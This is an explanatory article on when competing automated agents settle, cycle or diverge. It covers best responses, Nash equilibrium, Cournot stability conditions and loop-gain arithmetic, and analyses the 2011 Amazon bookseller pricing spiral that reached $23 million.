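# Stability of competition between AI agents that react to each other's actions

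## What does it mean for agents to optimise relative to each other's actions?

Automated agents compete when programs, each acting for a different owner, choose prices, bids or other actions, and each program's payoff depends on what the others choose. Repricing software on online marketplaces is a common example. Other examples are bidding programs in advertising auctions and trading algorithms on stock exchanges, and researchers now also run pricing experiments with language models. A reaction rule is any rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what the other agents have done, whether that rule is two lines of arithmetic or a neural network.

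Each agent changes the problem the others face when it improves its own strategy. A program can find the shortest route on a fixed map and be done, but if it finds the most profitable price, its rivals change their prices in response and that price may no longer be the best. The agents' actions may settle, cycle, change without ever repeating, or escalate until something stops them, as when two bookselling programs pushed the price of one textbook past $23 million. Economists have studied this problem since 1838 and supplied most of the vocabulary, and computer scientists who work on learning algorithms added the rest.

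### Three senses of "relative"

People use the phrase "relative to each other's actions" for three arrangements that behave differently enough to be worth distinguishing.

Some programs compute their action directly from a rival's action. For example, Amazon's Automate Pricing tool lets sellers use a rule that sets a product's price below, at or just above the lowest price in the store, in near real time. The seller must enter a minimum price, and a maximum is optional. The rule does not refer to profit, cost or demand. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) used high-frequency price data to document that some online retailers respond automatically to rivals' price changes. They then modelled the retailers' algorithms as functions of rivals' prices and found that simple functions can raise the general level of prices, a surprising result given that sellers can be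 seen matching and undercutting each other.

Other agents have an objective of their own, such as profit, and take rivals into account only because the best way to achieve it depends on what the rivals do. For example, a seller of this kind considers a rival's price only because it affects how many customers the seller gets.

In the remaining arrangement, the objective is itself a comparison, such as earning more than the rival or holding the largest share of the market. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) gives the example of two search engines competing to maximise market share, where every point one gains is lost by the other. A comparison can also enter through the way agents are selected. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), selecting AI systems on their performance relative to other agents turns one agent's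 loss into another's gain, and could favour dispositions such as spite. A company selects in this way if it keeps whichever pricing program outperforms its competitors' programs, even if each program only maximises its own profit.

A small example shows how much the three arrangements differ. Sellers A and B offer similar mugs that cost nothing to make. If A charges a dollars and B charges b dollars, A sells 12 − 2a + b mugs a day, and B sells 12 − 2b + a. Each seller loses customers when it raises its own price and gains some when the other raises its price. A's price under each arrangement is as follows.

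| B's price | A prices 1% below B | A maximises its own profit | A maximises its lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.98 | $3.50 | $3.00 |
| $4 | $3.96 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| $6 | $5.94 | $4.50 | $3.00 |

When B charges $2, the undercutting formula follows it down, although A would earn more at $3.50. When B charges $4, a seller that cares about its own profit charges $4 too, and both earn $32 a day. A seller that cares about its lead cuts to $3, which lowers its own profit to $30 and B's to $28. It has paid $2 to cost its rival $4. (That the last column never changes is a quirk of this demand formula.)

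### Best response and Nash equilibrium

The middle column of the table lists A's best responses. A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff if the others keep doing what they do now. In the example, A's profit is a(12 − 2a + b), which is greatest at a = 3 + b/4. Similarly, B's best response is b = 3 + a/4. If B starts at $8, A responds with $5, B with $4.25 and A with about $4.06, and the prices converge to $4. At that point neither agent can raise its profit by changing its price, because $4 is the best response to $4.

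A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium when each agent's action is a best response to the others' actions. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such a combination "self-countering" and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may choose at random with fixed probabilities. Without this randomness, some games have no equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, since the loser would always do better by switching. The equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

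Nash proved that an equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that after more than seven decades, nobody knows of a rule that players can compute quickly at every step and that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. They conjecture that no such rule exists unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy. Players can reach an equilibrium much more easily in some games, including the mugs example.

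Two games recur in this subject. One is price competition, which economists name after Joseph Bertrand. Sellers set prices and buyers decide how much to buy. If the goods are identical and buyers always choose the lowest price, a rival can take the whole market from a seller who charges more than cost by charging slightly less. When sellers have equal costs, the only equilibrium price is therefore marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, and sellers make no profit. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call the Nash equilibrium of the one-round pricing game the "competitive outcome", and the competitive price is the price in that equilibrium. When the goods differ, as the mugs in the example do, the competitive price is above cost. For the mugs, it is $4.

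In quantity competition, sellers decide how much to bring to market, and the price depends on the total. Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838) imagines two owners of identical mineral springs, each choosing the most profitable output given the other's. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total number of litres sold, and there are no costs. Each owner's best response is then to subtract the other's output from 12 and sell half the remainder, so the equilibrium is 4 litres each at a price of 4. A seller's best response falls when the rival sells more, whereas with the mugs it rises when the rival charges more. Cournot also gave what is probably the earliest analysis of whether such an equilibrium is stable. If one owner strays from it by mistake, he wrote, "a series of reactions, constantly declining in amplitude" brings the owner back, and he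 drew these reactions as a staircase of shrinking steps.

### Families of reaction rule

Six families cover nearly all the agents that researchers have studied or that companies run.

- A fixed formula turns the rivals' latest actions into the agent's next one and never changes, like the lowest-price rule in Amazon's tool.
- A best-responding agent works out in every round which action would pay most if the others repeated what they just did.
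- An agent that takes gradient steps shifts its action part of the way in the direction that would have raised its payoff, and its step size determines how far it moves in response to one round of feedback.
- A no-regret learner adjusts its choices so that its average payoff approaches that of the best single fixed action in hindsight, whatever the others do.
- Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, later payoffs included, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.
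- A language-model agent receives its goal in a written prompt and the market's history as text, and answers with an action.

The families need very different amounts of information. A best-responding seller has to know how demand works and what its rival charges, while some no-regret learners see only their own profit. The families also differ in whether their strategies change over time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes agents with a fixed strategy, whose actions change from round to round, from adaptive agents, whose strategies change as well. A rival that has studied an adaptive agent's past behaviour may therefore be preparing for a strategy the agent no longer uses.

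Bichler and colleagues observe that a language model, unlike the other learners, has no built-in payoff formula or regret criterion and has only the prompt, its memory and whatever data the interface passes to it. Researchers can prove theorems about a gradient step, but they mostly have to study prompted models through experiments.

### Where play can end up

Cournot's two owners can illustrate most of the possible outcomes. Suppose both start at 6 litres and take gradient steps. When each sells q litres, an owner who sells slightly more gains 12 − 3q per extra litre, so each owner's next output is q plus the step size times (12 − 3q).

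With a step size of 0.1, the outputs run 6, 5.4, 4.98, 4.69 and so on down to 4, a rest point where play settles. With a step size of two thirds, they run 6, 2, 6, 2, with the market flooded one day and short the next. This is a cycle, in which play keeps repeating the same sequence of actions. With a step size of 1, they run 6, 0, 12, and the formula then gives −12. The distance from equilibrium doubles every round, which is called divergence. All three runs have the same game, goal and equilibrium, and differ only in step size. This example cycles only when the step size is exactly two thirds, but other games and rules produce cycles over wide ranges of settings.

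No real quantity or price diverges for long, because eventually a spring runs dry, a budget runs out, or a price reaches the seller's minimum. Play then often stays at a bound, meaning a limit that someone has imposed on actions or on their rate of change. For example, two sellers who each price 1% below the other will keep lowering their prices until they reach their minimum, then stay there. This looks like a rest point from outside, but moving the limit can show the difference. If the sellers lower their minimum from $2 to $1 and the price follows, the limit was keeping the price from falling further.

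The last possibility is chaos, in which play stays within bounds but never repeats, and tiny differences at the start grow quickly. A linear rule like the owners' gradient step cannot produce chaos, but many learning rules are nonlinear. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied how players learn in games with fixed, randomly drawn payoffs. Play ended in a single rest point, in one of several, in a cycle or in chaos. For games with very many possible actions, the range of settings in which play settled shrank towards zero as the number of players grew. Random payoffs are a doubtful guide to markets, where payoffs have a good deal of structure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports no known observations of chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems as of early 2025.

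Whether play has "converged" also depends on what one measures. The owners who alternate between 6 litres and 2 sell 4 on average, which is the equilibrium output, but they never sell 4 on any given day. Each earns 0 on the days they both sell 6 and 16 on the days they both sell 2, for an average of 8 a day, compared with 16 in equilibrium.

Average convergence means that play, averaged over all rounds so far, approaches equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence means that the actual play settles, which *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) defines as the learner's strategies approaching the set of equilibrium strategies over time. Many classical theorems about learning in games concern only the average. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (2023) recounts that the average play of no-regret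 learners approaches Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but the play itself may move away from it. Outside zero-sum games, the average is only guaranteed to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no agent would have done better by sticking to one fixed action throughout.

Matching pennies clearly shows the gap between average and actual play. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that for a broad family of no-regret learners, in an idealised version where time runs continuously, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, while the averages approach half heads and half tails. The average is therefore the wrong measure for anyone who has to live with the system. *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games* (2020) likewise argues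 that only last-iterate convergence, meaning convergence of the actual play, describes how the system evolves. Sometimes average and actual play do agree. *No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* (2019) proves that in quantity competition the payoffs of no-regret learners approach their equilibrium values on average and, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, in actual play. The alternating owners do not contradict this because they are not no-regret learners; a constant 4 litres would have earned each of them 16 a day instead of 8.

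### Stable and desirable

Agents at a rest point may all be worse off than they could be. If both mug sellers charged $6, they would each earn $36 a day, more than the $32 they earn at the competitive price of $4. But the best response to $6 is $4.50. A seller that cuts its price to $4.50 earns $40.50 a day, while the other earns $27. Cournot found the same problem in his example of two spring owners. The monopoly output is best for both owners, but it does not last without a formal agreement because each can gain for a while by departing from it.

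That argument assumes that agents best-respond to their rival's current action. Other reaction rules can keep prices high and stable. In simulations of sellers with identical goods, Bichler and colleagues found that most standard learning algorithms ended up pricing close to marginal cost. The exception was two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours the price with the most optimistic profit estimate. Their price stayed near the top of the permitted range, at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the ceiling). Some language-model agents also kept prices well above cost when they played against copies of themselves, while others, running through a different interface, moved towards the competitive price.

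Play can be stable near the monopoly price, which is good for sellers and bad for buyers, and just as stable at cost, where buyers do well and sellers make no profit. Instability is not always harmful either, since a price that cycles within a few cents of the competitive level does little damage to anyone.

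## Why did two bookselling programs drive a price to $23 million?

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on how fruit flies develop. The book was out of print. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering new ones. The cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen suspected a joke, but both sellers were established businesses, with over 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings in the previous year. By the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million. He kept checking the page for the next week and described what he saw in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011).

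Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen concluded that both sellers were using automatic pricing with no check on whether the resulting price made sense.

### The arithmetic of one round

On the day of the discovery bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, a figure that Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* supplies. From there profnath's rule gives 0.9983 × $2,198,177.95, or about $2,194,441, and bordeebook's rule then gives 1.270589 times that, or about $2,788,233. One full round of reactions has multiplied bordeebook's price by

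0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684.

This number is the loop gain, the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks over one full round of mutual reactions. Here it is above 1, so the price rose about 27% each day and doubled roughly every three days.

The calculated prices closely match the recorded ones. Two rounds from the starting price give $3,536,675, and Eisen noted $3,536,675.57 at the end of his second day. Ten rounds give about $23,698,697, which is $41 more than the peak of $23,698,655.93, a difference that rounding in the multipliers can explain. Sixteen more rounds would have raised the price above $1 billion.

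### What the sellers were probably trying to do

Eisen could observe the two multipliers but had to guess the reasons for them. He found profnath's easy to explain. The seller presumably had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin, like a shop that charges $9.98 when its neighbour charges $10.00.

The other multiplier puzzled Eisen, because a seller that always charges 27% more than a visible competitor should expect no sales. Bordeebook may have relied on its much longer record of good feedback to attract cautious buyers, but Eisen doubted that many people would pay so much extra for reassurance. He thought it more likely that bordeebook did not own the book. It had seen someone else's listing and put up its own, and would have to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in. Its price therefore had to be comfortably higher than the cost of that copy. This is plausible,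 but Eisen had no direct evidence of what bordeebook had in stock.

Both rules make sense on this account. Undercutting by a fifth of a percent is cautious, and a 27% margin is reasonable for a reseller who has to buy and post a copy. Neither rule can have taken the used copies into account, because prices reached the millions while there were fifteen offers starting at $35.54. Neither seems to have depended on what the book had cost the seller or whether anyone was buying it.

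### How the spiral ended

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times $106.23. Eisen writes only that somebody noticed. Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, says it was profnath. This is the most likely reading because profnath's price moved first, and its usual multiplier of 0.9983 would have kept it at about $23.7 million. Nobody needed to change bordeebook's price by hand, because its rule depended only on profnath's current price and so automatically followed it down by a factor of 175,000, just as it had on the way up.

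Resetting a price does not change the loop gain. If both sellers had kept their rules, the same spiral would have started again from $134.97 and passed the old peak after 51 rounds, or about seven weeks. A similar spiral may have begun, because Anderson found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. But the original rules would have taken bordeebook's price through $171.20, $217.15 and $275.45, and profnath's through $170.91, $216.78 and $274.98. Neither sequence includes $237.19, so somebody had probably changed a rule or a price by hand, or another seller had become involved.

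Three days later profnath had dropped out, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*. By then bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a third seller offered one in better condition for $197.67. Bordeebook's price was still odd, but the original loop had ended when profnath left. A maximum price in either seller's program would have stopped both prices much earlier, since each price was based on the other.

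### When do two linear rules settle?

The same calculation works for any two sellers whose rules multiply the rival's price by a number and add a constant. Call their prices p1 and p2:

p1 = a·p2 + b

p2 = c·p1 + d

In Eisen's case a is 0.9983, c is 1.270589, and b and d are zero. To follow one round, put the second formula into the first. Seller 1's next price is

a·(c·p1 + d) + b = a·c·p1 + (b + a·d).

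At a rest point the next price equals the current one. Solving for that price gives

p1 = (b + a·d) / (1 − a·c).

Suppose p1 is $1 above this rest point. The constants are the same in every round, so only the multipliers affect the deviation. It is a·c dollars after one round and (a·c)ⁿ dollars after n rounds, so the loop gain is a·c. If the size of a·c is below 1, the deviation dies out and the prices settle at the rest point from any start. If it is above 1, the prices move away from the rest point, even though the rest point still exists. If a·c is negative, the price jumps from one side of the rest point to the other in each round, and the same test applies to the size of a·c.

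The mug sellers from the previous section pass the stability test easily. Each seller's best response is $3 plus a quarter of the other's price, so the loop gain is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. The formula puts the rest point at (3 + 3/4) / (1 − 1/16), which is $4. B's price started at $8, which is $4 above the rest point, and a single round shrank that gap to a sixteenth of its size, or 25 cents.

For profnath and bordeebook the formula gives a rest point of zero, because neither rule contains a constant. Any positive price is a deviation from zero, and a gain of 1.2684 makes it grow. Two purely proportional rules can never bring prices to a sensible level and hold them there. Prices grow without limit if the gain is above 1, shrink toward zero if it is below 1, and stay where they started if it is exactly 1. The rules lack an anchor, some quantity such as the seller's own cost that stays fixed when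 the rival's price moves. If profnath had charged the average of $40 and bordeebook's price, the gain would have been 0.5 × 1.270589, or about 0.64, and the prices would have settled at roughly $55 and $70.

A gain below 1 doesn't guarantee a reasonable price, though. Suppose profnath had kept its rule and bordeebook had added a flat $30 to profnath's price. The gain would have been 0.9983, which is stable, but the rest point would have been about $17,617 for profnath and $17,647 for bordeebook. Prices would also have approached it very slowly, because with a gain so close to 1, the distance to the rest point takes about 400 rounds to halve.

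Rules that only add or subtract a fixed amount have a gain of exactly 1, and sellers can easily write them. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, report that simple if-then pricing tools remain far more common in online retail than complex AI or reinforcement learning. For their experiment they built a dashboard, modelled on commercial ones, that lets a seller match a rival's price or go above or below it by a chosen whole number. If one seller goes $2 above and the other $1 below, both prices rise by $1 every round. The prices rise at a steady rate but never stop on their own, so every participant must decide in advance what happens when a computed price leaves the permitted range.

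The dashboard also lets sellers use one formula while they hold the winning offer and another while they do not. A single product of multipliers does not describe rules that switch like this. If the rules are smooth curves, the test still works near a rest point, with the slopes of the two rules at that point replacing a and c.

### Undercutting all the way down

The two sellers from the previous section who each price 1% below the other have a loop gain of 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. By the test above, their prices converge, towards zero if there is no minimum price. If the price starts at $20, a seller whose copies cost $5 each would be selling at a loss after about 70 rounds, and the price would reach one cent after about 380.

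In a 2011 MobileRead forum thread about Eisen's post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (kjk, 2011), a reader asked what would happen to a book if two sellers both set their price at 0.998 times the lowest price. Another user replied that there were many such books, though fewer than before because many sellers had realised what their software was doing, and that their prices quickly fell to a penny. An anonymous forum comment is weak evidence of how often this happened, but the mechanism it describes is right.

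This pair is stable in the technical sense and Eisen's is not, but the stable pair may well be worse for the sellers. At an absurdly high price, they miss a sale they might have made. At an absurdly low one, they attract buyers and lose money on every order. High prices are also easier to notice. A biologist wrote a blog post about the $23 million textbook, which nobody would have done if it had been priced at a cent.

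### Why neither rule was unstable by itself

The runaway price can't be attributed to one seller's program alone, because the loop gain is the product of both sellers' multipliers. The table pairs each seller's rule with different partners.

| One seller charges | The other charges | Loop gain | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 × rival's price | 1.270589 × rival's price | 1.2684 | Both prices rise 27% a round |
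| 0.9983 × rival's price | $40, always | 0 | Settles at $39.93 and $40 |
| $40, always | 1.270589 × rival's price | 0 | Settles at $40 and $50.82 |
| 0.9983 × rival's price | 0.9983 × rival's price | 0.9966 | Both prices fall slowly towards zero |
| 0.75 × rival's price | 1.270589 × rival's price | 0.9529 | Both prices fall 5% a round towards zero |

Against a seller with a fixed price, both rules do what their owners presumably intended. If bordeebook's rule faces a seller who undercuts it by a quarter, the price collapses instead of exploding. *Competition law in the era of algorithms* (Freund and Picht, 2018) accurately says that the two strategies drove the price to an absurd level "in their interaction". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving automated systems, lists the case under a heading that attributes it to "Amazon Algorithmic Pricing", which is misleading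 because the rules belonged to the sellers and neither program caused the increase alone.

This makes the problem hard to catch in advance. If profnath had tested its rule on a year of other sellers' recorded prices, the rule would have passed no matter which seller it later faced, because recorded prices do not react and the loop gain in such a test is zero. The danger was not visible in profnath's own settings either. To bring the gain below 1 against bordeebook, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21%, and it could only have known that by knowing bordeebook's multiplier. A seller can look for such a partner, though. Eisen worked out both rules from the public page within days and could predict the sellers' prices to five significant digits.

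### Longer rings and faster reactions

Eisen remarked that more than two sellers could produce even stranger results. The simplest extension is a ring, in which A prices by reference to B, B by reference to C, and C by reference to A. A deviation passes through all three rules before it returns to its starting point, so the loop gain is the product of the three multipliers. The same rule applies to a ring of any length. If A and B each undercut by 2% and C charges 3% more than A, the gain is 0.98 × 0.98 × 1.03, or about 0.989, and all three prices fall. If C raises its margin to 5%, the gain becomes about 1.008 and all three prices rise, doubling about every 83 rounds. B's price now rises instead of falling, although B's own rule is unchanged and does not depend on C's margin.

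When each seller reacts to several rivals at once, deviations spread along many loops, and the product of the multipliers around a single loop no longer determines whether prices settle. That depends instead on the spectral radius of the full table of multipliers, which has one row and one column per seller. The spectral radius is the factor by which deviations grow or shrink per step in the long run. If it is below 1, prices settle, as before.

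These formulas don't include time because the loop gain is measured per round. If profnath and bordeebook had updated every hour instead of every day, the price would have gone through the same sequence from $2.2 million to $23.7 million in ten hours instead of ten days. A pair with a gain below 1 would likewise have settled sooner. Speeding up only one seller changes little. If profnath had checked every minute, it would have kept computing the same price, 0.9983 times bordeebook's, until bordeebook moved, so the slower seller determines how fast the price changes. If both sellers update at the same instant instead of taking turns, a deviation takes two updates to go around the loop, but the condition for settling is the same.

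The spring owners in the previous section settled with a small step size and diverged with a large one because reacting more strongly changes the multipliers. Reacting more often leaves the multipliers the same but gives people less time to notice what is happening. At one round a day, people had ten days between the first sighting and the peak. At one round a minute, they would have had ten minutes.

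## When does repeatedly best-responding lead to an equilibrium?

The two booksellers followed formulas that didn't take profit into account. A best-responding seller does try to maximize profit, but it assumes that its rivals will repeat their last actions. Because the rivals are adjusting too, this assumption is usually wrong until everyone stops adjusting. Whether they ever stop depends mostly on how strongly they react and how many of them react at once.

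If all agents move at the same time, each round replaces the list of their current actions, x, with the list of their best responses to it, B(x). Repeated rounds give x, B(x), B(B(x)) and so on. A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions that the map B leaves unchanged.

### The eigenvalue test

To see whether play returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance, we can put the reaction slopes in a table with one row and one column per agent. The entry in row i and column j is the change in agent i's best response when agent j raises its action by one unit. The diagonal entries are zero because an agent's best response doesn't depend on its own previous action.

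An eigenvalue of this table is a number by which one round multiplies some pattern of deviations without changing the pattern's shape. All small deviations die out if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, but almost every small deviation eventually grows if any eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size. The largest of these sizes is the spectral radius from the previous section, here computed for best responses instead of pricing formulas.

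In Cournot's example of two spring owners, each owner's best response falls by half a litre when the other sells one litre more, so both slopes are −1/2. If both sell a litre more than the equilibrium amount, each responds by selling half a litre too little, which makes one eigenvalue −1/2. If one sells a litre too much and the other a litre too little, the first responds with half a litre too much and the second with half a litre too little, so the other eigenvalue is 1/2. Both eigenvalues are below 1 in size, so the owners settle at the equilibrium.

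### Two firms settle, four do not

Now suppose n firms sell the same good, and the price minus the unit cost is 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each firm's best response is to produce (1 − R)/2, where R is its rivals' total output. In equilibrium each firm produces 1/(n + 1).

If every firm produces d more than its equilibrium output, each firm's rivals together produce (n − 1)d too much, and it responds by producing (n − 1)d/2 less than its equilibrium output. One eigenvalue is therefore −(n − 1)/2. The other eigenvalues correspond to patterns in which the firms' deviations add up to zero. In these patterns, a firm that produces d too much faces rivals who together produce d too little, so its next output is only d/2 too high. These eigenvalues are therefore all 1/2, and the deviations halve each round. Only an error that all the firms share can grow, because each firm tries to correct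 the whole of it alone.

Theocharis published this result in 1960. According to *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, by Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, Palander had stated a more general condition in Swedish in 1939: the number of rivals times the slope of the reaction must be less than 1 in absolute value. In the table, every firm starts at 0.3.

| Firms | Equilibrium output | Critical eigenvalue | Output of each firm, round by round |
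|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | −0.5 | 0.3, 0.35, 0.325, 0.338, … |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, … |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.3, 0.05, 0.425, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, … |
| 5 | 0.167 | −2 | 0.3, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, … |

When firms repeatedly best-respond, two firms converge to the equilibrium, while three oscillate around it forever, with swings whose size depends on their starting outputs. With four firms, the distance from equilibrium grows by half each round until the best-response formula gives a negative output. Because output can't be negative, the firms' outputs end up cycling between 0 and 0.5.

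This is bad for the firms. On days when all four produce, their total output is 2, twice what buyers would take at a price equal to cost, and on the other days they have nothing to sell. Even averaged over time, each firm's output is 0.25 a day, above the equilibrium 0.2, because output cannot fall below zero and this limit cuts off only the downward swings.

Cánovas and colleagues proved that five or more firms with equal costs always end up in this all-or-nothing cycle unless their total output starts at exactly the equilibrium total. The same exception exists for four firms. If they start at 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to the equilibrium total of 0.8, they move to 0.15, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.25 and then towards 0.2 each. But a randomly chosen start has zero probability of adding up to exactly the equilibrium total.

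Unequal costs can make the equilibrium stable in a market with four firms. In one example from the same paper, demand starts at a price of 1, three firms have a unit cost of 0.8 and the fourth has a unit cost of 0.2. Starting from zero output, the low-cost firm ends up producing 0.4 and the others produce nothing. This equilibrium is stable because the three firms that dropped out no longer react to small changes, so their best-response slopes are zero. If those three firms have a unit cost of 0.5 instead, they enter and leave in alternate rounds, while the low-cost firm switches between 0.1 and 0.4.

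Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* that with a linear price formula, simultaneous best responses approach either an equilibrium or a two-round cycle, whatever the number of firms and their costs. This rules out more complicated behavior, such as a cycle of seven rounds. The proof compares two histories of play. If every firm produces less in one history than in the other, every firm will produce more in the next round and less again in the round after. This happens because each firm produces more when its rivals produce less. One can therefore find sequences of outputs that, viewed every second round, always rise or always fall. These sequences must converge, because outputs can neither go below zero nor grow without limit.

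This result depends on linear demand. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, consider demand where buyers always spend the same total. They note that best responses can then be unstable with just two firms. They also prove that gradient steps can be chaotic, while a rule in which firms treat prices as given converges.

### Moving part of the way

A firm can react more cautiously by moving only a fraction λ of the way from its current output to its best response. Economists call this inertia. If every firm is d above equilibrium, the best response is (n − 1)d/2 below it, so the next deviation is

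(1 − λ)·d − λ·(n − 1)·d/2 = (1 − λ(n + 1)/2)·d.

The deviation shrinks if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires

λ < 4/(n + 1).

The other eigenvalues become 1 − λ/2, which stays between 0 and 1 for any fraction λ, so they don't prevent convergence. To converge, four firms must move less than 80% of the way to their best responses each round. If they start at 0.3 and move halfway, each firm's output goes to 0.175, 0.206, then 0.198, and soon settles at 0.2. Ten firms must move less than 36% of the way, and a hundred firms less than 4%.

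Ibrahim et al. (2021) likewise report that the equilibrium of a linear Cournot market stays stable as firms enter, if the adjustment is small enough. They also report that limits on each firm's capacity can prevent the instability, even with many firms. Smaller adjustments slow convergence, though. If each of a hundred firms moves 3% of the way to its best response each round, differences between their outputs take about 46 rounds to halve.

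The condition also depends on the number of firms, which no single firm controls. Suppose six firms each move halfway to their best response and the market is stable. If a seventh firm enters with the same rule, the critical eigenvalue becomes exactly −1 and any error shared by all the firms oscillates forever. With an eighth firm, the oscillation grows. The original six firms have not changed their rules, and a firm that tuned its rule on last year's market would have no warning of the instability.

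*Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) shows, however, that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors may enlarge the range of settings in which the equilibrium is stable. The calculation above assumes that all firms make the same correction at the same time, which is most plausible when they have bought the same software.

### Taking turns

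The four firms can also settle without any inertia if they move one at a time, because each firm sees the corrections that earlier movers have made and does not repeat them. From 0.3 each, the first firm cuts its output to 0.05. The second now faces a smaller total, so it cuts only to 0.175, and the third and fourth move to about 0.238 and 0.269. After three rounds of turns, the outputs are 0.197, 0.182, 0.192 and 0.214, all within 0.02 of equilibrium.

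This works from any starting point, because linear Cournot competition is a potential game. In such a game, a single function of everyone's actions goes up whenever one player changes its own action to its own advantage. For firms with equal costs, one such function is

P = Q − (sum of squared outputs) − (sum of products over all pairs of firms).

When only one firm changes its output, P changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. When all four firms produce 0.3, P is 0.3. If only the first firm cuts its output to 0.05, its profit rises by 0.0625, so P rises to 0.3625. If all four firms make that cut together, P falls to 0.175, because their combined cuts overshoot the outputs at which P reaches its maximum of 0.4.

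The same argument rules out cycles in any potential game where players take turns. As Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, the potential would have to rise at every step of a cycle of improving moves and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. With finitely many actions, play must therefore stop at a point where no player can improve. The order of moves hardly matters, as long as every player who could gain eventually gets a turn.

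Congestion games, such as drivers choosing between roads that slow down as traffic builds up, are potential games too, but the guarantee does not hold when all the drivers react strongly at once. In *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2022), Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues studied a large population choosing between two resources whose delays rise in proportion to use. All agents shift at the same time towards the resource that has had shorter delays. There is only one equilibrium, but if the agents respond strongly enough to differences in delay, their choices move away from it and become cyclic or chaotic. Giving older delays less weight can prevent chaos. For example, when 40% of agents use the first resource in equilibrium, agents who weigh all past delays equally can behave chaotically, while agents who halve the weight of the past in each round at worst alternate between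 two states.

For software agents, the timing of updates can matter as much as the pricing rule. Agents all move at once if a marketplace processes their changes in one nightly batch, but if it accepts changes as they arrive, later movers can see what earlier ones did.

### Guarantees that hold in any order

In some games, play converges whether agents move together or in turn. The simplest case is a contraction. The sum of the absolute slopes in an agent's row of the table is the most its best response can move when each rival moves by at most one unit. If this sum stays below some number smaller than 1 for every agent and every combination of actions, each agent that moves lands closer to equilibrium than the most distant agent was before, so the largest distance keeps shrinking until play settles. For the mug sellers the sum is 1/4, so they converge from any pair of prices. For n identical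 Cournot firms it is (n − 1)/2, so competing firms meet the condition only when there are two of them, which matches Palander's condition.

A contraction requires weak reactions, but in a supermodular game, repeatedly best-responding can lead to an equilibrium even when reactions are strong, because they all go in the same direction. In such a game, a player gains more from raising its own action when its rivals raise theirs, so its best response never falls when a rival's action rises (Chen and Gazzale, 2004). The mug sellers are an example. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) lists many others, including bank runs, arms races and the adoption of new technology.

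Such games tend to settle because play from any starting point stays between two paths that each lead to an equilibrium. The lower path starts with every player at its lowest possible action. The first round of best responses can only raise actions, which raises the next round's, and so on until play reaches the lowest equilibrium. The upper path starts with every player at its highest action and falls to the highest equilibrium in the same way. In the mug example, prices rise from $0 to $3, $3.75 and $3.94 on the lower path, and fall from $12 to $6, $4.50 and $4.13 on the upper one. Both paths converge to $4, so every path between them must too.

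Milgrom and Roberts proved that play eventually lies between the lowest and highest equilibrium for a broad class of adaptive behaviour, including best-responding. If there is only one equilibrium, play converges to it. According to Chen and Gazzale, the class also includes Bayesian learning and fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to how often its rival has chosen each action.

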